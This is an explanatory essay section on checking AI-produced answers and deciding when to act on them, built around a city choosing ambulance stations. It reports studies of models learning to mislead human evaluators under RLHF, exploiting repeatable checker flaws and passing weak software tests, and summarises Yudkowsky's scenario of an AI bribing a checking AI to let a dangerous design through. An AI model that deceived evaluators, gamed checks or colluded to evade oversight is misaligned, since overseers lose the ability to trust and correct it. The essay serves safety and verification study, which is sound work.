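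Asking more judges doesn't reliably help either. Iyengar found that a third of one model's wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. On those problems, taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one brought no real gain. On a set of science questions, where fewer wrong answers fooled most of the judges, it raised the share of right answers by up to 4.8 percentage points.

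### Answers shaped by the checker

The checker that skipped district 6 accepted 11% of wrong plans chosen blindly, but it accepted every plan from the landowner who had noticed the gap. Testing a checker on random wrong answers can miss such a weakness. If a checker accepts 1,000 out of a million wrong plans, a test with 300 random ones would include none of those 1,000 about 74% of the time. A bound on the chance of accepting any given wrong answer, like the one for Freivalds' coin-toss test, avoids this problem, but juries and software tests have no such bound.

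Solvers can move towards a checker's weak spots without any intention to deceive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, took two small models and trained them with rewards that imitated human approval. One model answered questions about long passages, with 35 paid readers given three minutes to judge each answer. The other wrote programs, with ten students given ten minutes each. Before and after training, these people accepted the following shares of wrong answers:

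| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, rewards based on judgements of that task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, rewards based on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they hadn't become lazier. Rewarding actual correctness instead produced models that misled people far less. The models were small and the time limits short, so the percentages may not carry over to a patient expert jury, but an error rate measured before training would have been useless afterwards.

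*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, most of them about training, and concluded that an error's rate matters less than whether the solver can find the error and repeat it. In one experiment, researchers reversed the verdicts on a random 40% of questions, and a model still learned to solve 72% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 76% when the verdicts were correct. Another model collapsed when they reversed 30%. In a different experiment, researchers built a flaw into a checker so that it accepted any answer containing a certain word. The share of right answers ended up at 0.6%, compared with 86% with a sound checker. AI judges often have repeatable weaknesses like this, such as rewarding style over substance.

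Random errors are not harmless when the city has to pick one answer, though. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) had a small model answer each of a set of school mathematics questions 32 times and let a checker choose:

| Checker | Chosen answers that were right |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 77% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53% |
| 30% of verdicts reversed | 29% |
| Looks only at the format | 21% |
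| None (a single attempt) | 21% |

Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of training questions, but in a single choice among 32 candidates, each wrong candidate adds another chance of accepting a wrong answer. Both situations arise in a solver market, because its solvers learn over many rounds and the city picks a winner in each round.

### Code that passes its tests

The best recent evidence on accepted answers that are wrong comes from software, where people can go back and examine them. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source projects and uses automated tests to decide whether an AI agent's patch has fixed each one. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had AI models write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 20% of the patches from the 30 leading agents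 that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one case, 25 patches that could handle only text passwords had passed because the original tests tried no other kind.

Stricter tests can also reject correct solutions. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that, in 53 of the 500 tasks, Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove new tests that required details specific to one solution. Some of the 2,184 rejections may still be mistakes.

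For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others worked but were badly written.

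Half is therefore the share of patches that fell short of what the maintainers wanted, which the tests had never fully stated, rather than the share that malfunction. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after comments, as a human contributor would, and the newest of them dates from 2025. But the 68% shows how noisy the judgements of the people who set the standard can be, and the safety researchers in *TASTE* disagreed even more. Anyone measuring a checker against expert judgement should also measure how noisy that judgement is.

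### Measuring a checker

Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates, with their uncertainty, on the solver's own answers, along with the results of deliberate attacks. For the city, a full measurement could go like this:

1. **Plant known wrong answers.** The errors that the city plants to keep its checkers working can also show how many wrong answers get through. The city should plant several kinds, and take as many as possible from real solvers' failed attempts. Han notes that a checker can be excellent on random errors and still miss the ones a particular solver tends to make. The city can also ask questions that have no right answer, as *ImpossibleBench* (2025) does with programming tasks. If it asks for two stations that cover the six-district ring, any plan the checker accepts is a false acceptance. Some planted *right* answers will show how many good ones the checker rejects.

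Gorbett and colleagues suggest a way to test for shared errors without knowing the right answer. The city asks two checkers whether A is nearer than B to district 1, and separately whether B is nearer than A. The claims can't both be true, so if both checkers accept both claims, they have made an error together. The test gives only a minimum for shared errors, because it misses cases where both checkers consistently choose the wrong site.

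2. **Pay skilled people to find wrong answers that pass.** They should have the same tools and the same access to the checker as a determined solver, and earn a bounty for each success. When the city has repaired a weakness, it needs *new* planted answers to measure the result, since the repaired checker will reject the old ones by design.

3. **Limit submissions.** If each wrong entry has at most a one in 1,000 chance of passing, the chance that any of 20 gets through is at most 2%, whether or not they are independent. Here too, a deposit for each answer works better than a limit per account.

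4. **Keep a held-out check.** This is a further set of tests that solvers never see, which the city runs once on the winning answer after submissions close. It protects against solvers that practise on a copy of the public checker. Stroebl and colleagues could see that accepted programs were wrong only because they had a fuller set of tests in reserve. The city can publish a hash of the held-out tests beforehand, so that everyone can later confirm that nobody changed them. It needs a fresh set for each round, or solvers will tune their answers to it, as some did with Deep Funding's leaderboard.

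5. **Report an upper bound.** Zero acceptances among n planted answers doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If the rate were 3/n, the checker would still reject all of them about 5% of the time, since (1 − 3/n)ⁿ ≈ e⁻³. So the city can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 planted answers and 0.1% for 3,000.

The bound should cover the kind of error the checker accepts most often, because a clever solver will submit that kind. Suppose the city plants 100 wrong answers of each of four kinds, and the checker accepts 0, 0, 1 and 9 of them. The average acceptance rate is 2.5%, but the 95% upper bound for the last kind is about 15%.

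Showing that a false acceptance rate is very low takes a very large test. In the example with one right submission in 1,000, a single check would need a false acceptance rate of about one in 9,500 for 90% of accepted answers to be right. The city would have to plant about 28,000 wrong answers and see the checker reject every one to establish that the rate is that low, which is feasible if the checker is a program but not if it is a jury.

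The measurement also goes out of date. *Maestro Order* (2026) warns that false acceptance tends to rise as solvers discover what a checker wrongly accepts, and suggests watching for checkers that agree more often while later results get worse. The bound covers only answers like the planted ones, so the city should publish it with the outcome of the paid search and the number of people and hours involved.

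## Acting on a checked answer when the stakes are high

To decide whether to build, the city needs to know how often accepted plans are wrong, what it gains if the plan is right, and what it loses if the plan is wrong. A 10% risk of error may be fine for deciding where an idle ambulance should wait, but far too high for closing a hospital.

### The action threshold

Let B be the benefit of acting on a right answer and L the loss from acting on a wrong one, both compared with what would happen if the city refused the answer. If the answer has probability p of being right, acting on it gains

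pB − (1 − p)L

on average. This is positive when

p > L / (L + B).

If the loss would equal the benefit, the threshold is 50%. If it would be 99 times the benefit, the threshold is 99%.

Here p is the probability that an *accepted* answer is right. In the earlier example, where one submission in 1,000 is right, p reaches 99% only if the checker accepts fewer than about one in every 100,000 wrong answers.

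If the city's old stations are about to close, refusing every plan would also leave patients waiting, so the threshold for accepting a plan is lower. The rule uses averages, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $1 billion the same as a certain loss of $10 million. If losing $1 billion would bankrupt a city, it should count that loss as more than $1 billion.

### What the proof leaves open

Suppose the plan A, C, E would be worth $10 million to the city if it works and cost $40 million if it fails. The threshold probability of success is 40/(40 + 10) = 80%.

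The checker has proved that the plan reaches every district and that no two stations would. Both proofs take the travel table as given. The city is also assuming that the table is right, and that future demand will leave an ambulance free when someone calls. Say the chance of a mistake in the proofs is one in 10,000, the table has a 95% chance of being good enough and the demand forecast has a 90% chance. If these are independent, the chance that the plan works is

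0.9999 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 85%.

That is enough to build. But if failure would cost $90 million, the threshold would be 90% and the plan wouldn't meet it. Checking the proofs again wouldn't be enough, because even perfect proofs would add less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Driving the routes again might raise the table's 95% to 99%, which would bring the total to 89%. The city would have to get the rest from a better demand forecast.

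The two proved claims don't need the same standard of evidence either. If the claim about coverage is false, people in some district wait too long for help, whereas if two stations would have been enough, the city has paid for a station it didn't need.

### Mistakes that can be corrected

The threshold is lower if the city can notice a mistake and undo it. Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment*, which tries to isolate an easier part of AI safety, defines a situation as low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Only average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The definition also requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take resources out of human control.

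Christiano makes this precise for a system that takes T decisions. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, and k the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from a result. The goal is for the total shortfall, compared with a system that does what people want, to grow no faster than

ρ × k × √T.

Suppose an AI system chooses where idle ambulances wait. A bad choice costs at most 10 minutes, and 50 choices pass before the system can learn from one. Leaving aside a constant factor, the bound is 5 minutes per choice over 10,000 choices and half a minute over a million. For the stations, T is 1 and ρ is $40 million, so the bound promises nothing. (Christiano's argument assumes that the system trains on a perfect measure of what people want. The bound has a proof for some simple kinds of learning, but for neural networks Christiano only expects something similar.)

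A trial can move a decision some of the way from high stakes towards low. The city could rent garages near A, C and E for six months and run ambulances from them. Suppose it would notice a share h of possible faults during the trial, at a cost of $3 million in wasted rent and poor service, while a fault it missed would still cost $40 million. The average loss from a wrong plan is then

h × $3 million + (1 − h) × $40 million.

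| Faults noticed in time | Threshold for going ahead |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 90% | 40% |
| All | 23% |

Even when the trial catches nine faults in ten, the one it misses accounts for most of the average loss. So it makes sense to design the trial around the faults that are easiest to miss, for instance by running it through the winter. A dishonest solver will choose a fault that stays hidden until the trial is over, so h, the chance that the trial catches a fault, may be close to zero against that solver.

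Building one station at a time also limits the loss, but it is a weaker test than it seems. Stations at A and C can work perfectly for a year without showing what happens when all three crews are out at once.

Some decisions cannot be undone. Nobody can take back instructions for making a weapon once they are published, or revive patients who died during a trial. A decision can also remove the means of reversing it, as when a city sells its old stations or gives an AI system control over the records that would reveal the system's mistakes.

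Christiano acknowledges that small steps can also be dangerous, because things can get worse through many small changes, none of which people understand. If the system gradually moves ambulances away from one district, people there may stop calling and drive to hospital themselves. The recorded response times would improve, and there would never be an obvious mistake to reverse.

### Yudkowsky's claim

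Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2022 that for the largest decision of all, neither checking nor trial and error would work. The decision is how to use a very capable AI to protect the world from other AIs. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Within about two years of the first developer that could destroy the world with AI, several others will be able to. Keeping your own AI weak therefore doesn't remove the danger.
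2. So somebody has to carry out a *pivotal act*, one large action that stops everyone else from building a lethal system. Yudkowsky's example is burning all the world's graphics processors, the chips that AI runs on. Yudkowsky offers it as a guide to the power required, not as a recommendation.
3. If people could work out such an act by themselves, they could do it now. The plan must therefore depend on things that the AI knows and people don't.
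4. People who lack that knowledge can't work out everything the plan would do.
5. A second AI can't safely check the plan for them, because sufficiently advanced AIs could make a deal with each other.
6. If the plan is bad, everyone dies, so nobody can learn from the failure and try again.

Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with broad abilities like a person's.

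Yudkowsky sets a low threshold for acting because he expects refusing to act to end in disaster too. Rather than demand 99% certainty, he would accept an AI that did the job with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people, but he claims we are not on course to get even that.

For step 4, Yudkowsky compares the plan to an air conditioner shown to someone in the thirteenth century. They could study the design and still not see why the air comes out cold, because it relies on physics they don't know. But they could switch it on and feel the air. Not knowing how something works therefore rules out checking it by inspection, but the argument needs step 6 to rule out checking it by trial. The argument also has to rule out certificates, such as proofs. A proof can depend on ideas no reader has met and still pass a mechanical check, so not knowing something doesn't imply being unable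 to check it.

Christiano replied in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. The two agree on a lot, including that AI systems could take control abruptly and that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But Christiano thinks people can learn a great deal from experiments and failures before that try, and rejects the idea of a pivotal act. Trustworthy AI could instead reduce the danger gradually by advancing safety research, demonstrating the risk convincingly and using up opportunities that a hostile AI would need to grow. Christiano also expects AI to be useful for this work before it is catastrophically dangerous.

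Christiano called Yudkowsky's view of checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", saying that in virtually every field of research and development, verifying work is much easier than producing it. He gives little argument for this claim, and Wentworth's objections apply to it. Christiano's rejection of pivotal acts seems more important. If he is right, people face many smaller decisions, a good share of which they can test or undo, rather than one enormous decision that they can neither test nor undo.

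AI results since 2022 support Christiano's position most in mathematics and software. People can rely on Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without reading it. The proofs about 123 software libraries are more relevant, since secure software gives a hostile AI fewer ways to break in. But Christiano's hopes also depend on delegating safety research, where even the experts in *TASTE* often disagreed about which proposal was better. None of the outputs people have checked so far is anything like a pivotal act, so they can't directly refute Yudkowsky's claim. They do show that step 4 fails for some kinds of answer, which is a reason to doubt a claim about every possible output.

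### Open agency

Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a way of organising large decisions so that no single AI system both makes the plan and carries it out. In this *open agency* model, the ambulance decision might go like this:

1. The council states its goal, its budget and its deadline.
2. Several AI models write competing plans, most of which the council will discard.
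3. Other models criticise and compare the plans.
4. The council chooses one.
5. Separate contractors and AI systems carry it out in small steps, each with its own budget.
6. Independent monitors report what happens, and the council revises the plan.

This resembles Buterin's arrangement of AI engines with a human at the wheel, but it also covers the work that follows once an answer is chosen. Drexler thinks it suits tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug, which already require many skills over a long time. A single system may be better for driving a car, which requires quick decisions.

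Drexler allows an arbitrarily capable model to fill any role, and relies on the separation of roles to limit what it can do. Because other systems have to carry out the plan, it must be written down outside the model that produced it. The council can reject any plan that is poorly explained, as Christiano would reject a program that doesn't obviously halt.

Yudkowsky's fifth step is a direct objection to this. In one example in *AGI Ruin*, an AI that designs a dangerous machine promises half the universe to any AI that checks the design and lets it through. Drexler replied that conspiracies become harder as they grow, because any member can defect, and that people can deliberately choose AI systems that differ from one another. That is a good reason to use many critics, but today's models may not differ enough. Models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer, so the critics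 could all miss a flaw without conspiring.

Another objection is that if you divide the work among several systems, either each is too limited to be useful or one of them is powerful enough to be dangerous alone. Drexler's model allows for the second possibility and relies on bounded tasks and monitoring to contain the danger. It is unclear whether they would contain a system much more capable than its monitors. The council must also choose among plans it may not understand. Open agency controls only the AI systems inside it, and Drexler acknowledges that protecting the world from dangerous agents elsewhere may take a degree of human coordination that is hard to achieve.

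### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, put more weight on proof. Their approach has three parts:

- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which supplies a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model

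In the ambulance example, the world model would describe traffic, crews and demand. The specification might allow at most a 1% chance in any month that more than a tenth of callers wait over eight minutes.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide enough confidence to act when the stakes are high. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

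The guarantee is only as good as the world model, and the paper gives a simple formula for this. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy with a proof for n steps meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose the traffic model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong on any given day. The guarantee is then 99.3% for a week, 69% for a year and less than 3% for ten years. These are minimums, since an error in the model won't always cause harm. A city with a 99% threshold could use this guarantee to approve an AI dispatcher for a week at a time, but not to approve a building meant to last for decades.

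The most common objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty. It can list everything drivers might do rather than predict what each one will do, and the proof then has to cover every possibility. But a cautious model may be useless. For example, "Every trip takes between 2 and 40 minutes" is almost certainly true, but no plan would pass the eight-minute rule under that model.

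They also argue that an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans only if the world can be modeled well. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that people could read and audit such a model. Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions can still be false, though people have a better chance of noticing.

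A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this cautious kind are feasible. The commenter thought monitoring the system for surprises was an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This criticism of monitoring seems mistaken. The proof holds only while the model is accurate, and monitoring checks that by comparing the model with events. Agustín Martinez Suñe, answering another critic, pointed out that the approach doesn't promise a failure rate of 0%, since the specification can set a permitted probability of harm.

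Open agency and guaranteed safe AI are compatible. The city could have rival AI systems propose and criticise plans, and require a proof for the parts it can model well. The council would still have to decide whether it believes the model that the proof relies on.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The main attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple initially directed the programme, which began in 2024 and aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped such a demonstration would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

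ARIA has since changed the plan substantially. In November 2025, it cancelled a competition for teams to develop specialised AI just before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary AI models were improving so fast that many of the abilities ARIA wanted would probably arrive anyway. ARIA moved the competition's £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It also cancelled a planned call for projects that would control physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that the riskiest AI might not become openly available.

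In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann, who now directs the programme, has made cybersecurity its first application. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices. *ARIA*, a funding notice from Innovate UK Business Connect, offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds a security product. AI tools will then verify the product, and a separate team will use AI to attack it.

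The programme is due to end in late 2027. Its cybersecurity projects should show whether AI can make proofs practical for software that people depend on. We will learn less from them about traffic or demand, because a computer is much easier to model than a city. Some earlier work on physical systems continues. One team interviewed more than 80 people in the drug industry to build mathematical models of its supply chains.

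Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust in a result will depend mostly on its specifications and assumptions, so the programme also funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. How much the AI agents can contribute still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are, which Ammann lists as an open question.

### A checklist for approving or refusing

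1. **Describe refusal.** Write down what will happen if you reject every answer, and measure the benefit and the loss against that.
2. **Set the threshold before you see the answer.** Work out L / (L + B). If you can't put a limit on L, don't approve on the strength of an estimated probability.
3. **Separate proof from assumption.** List what the checker established and what it took as given. Name a person to answer for each assumption.
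4. **Read the specification.** Someone independent of the solver should confirm that it describes what you want, and that the checker rejects answers you know to be bad.
5. **Use the cautious estimate.** Take the upper bound on false acceptances, from recent tests that included deliberate attacks.
6. **Ask who profits from a wrong answer.** If an outside gain could exceed any penalty, check every figure that the decision depends on before you commit.
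7. **Get different evidence.** At least one check should use a source that the others don't share.
8. **Look for a trial.** If you would otherwise go ahead, a trial that catches every fault is worth up to (1 − p)L. Ask which faults it would miss.
9. **Test the way back.** Name who can reverse the decision, what would alert them and how long they would have. Set aside the money. Refuse if the solver, or the system you are approving, could block the reversal or alter the records.
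10. **Set an end date.** Let the approval lapse unless somebody renews it after comparing the assumptions with events.
11. **Decide.** Approve if the cautious estimate is above the threshold. If it is below, pay for better evidence or a smaller first step, and refuse if neither is available.
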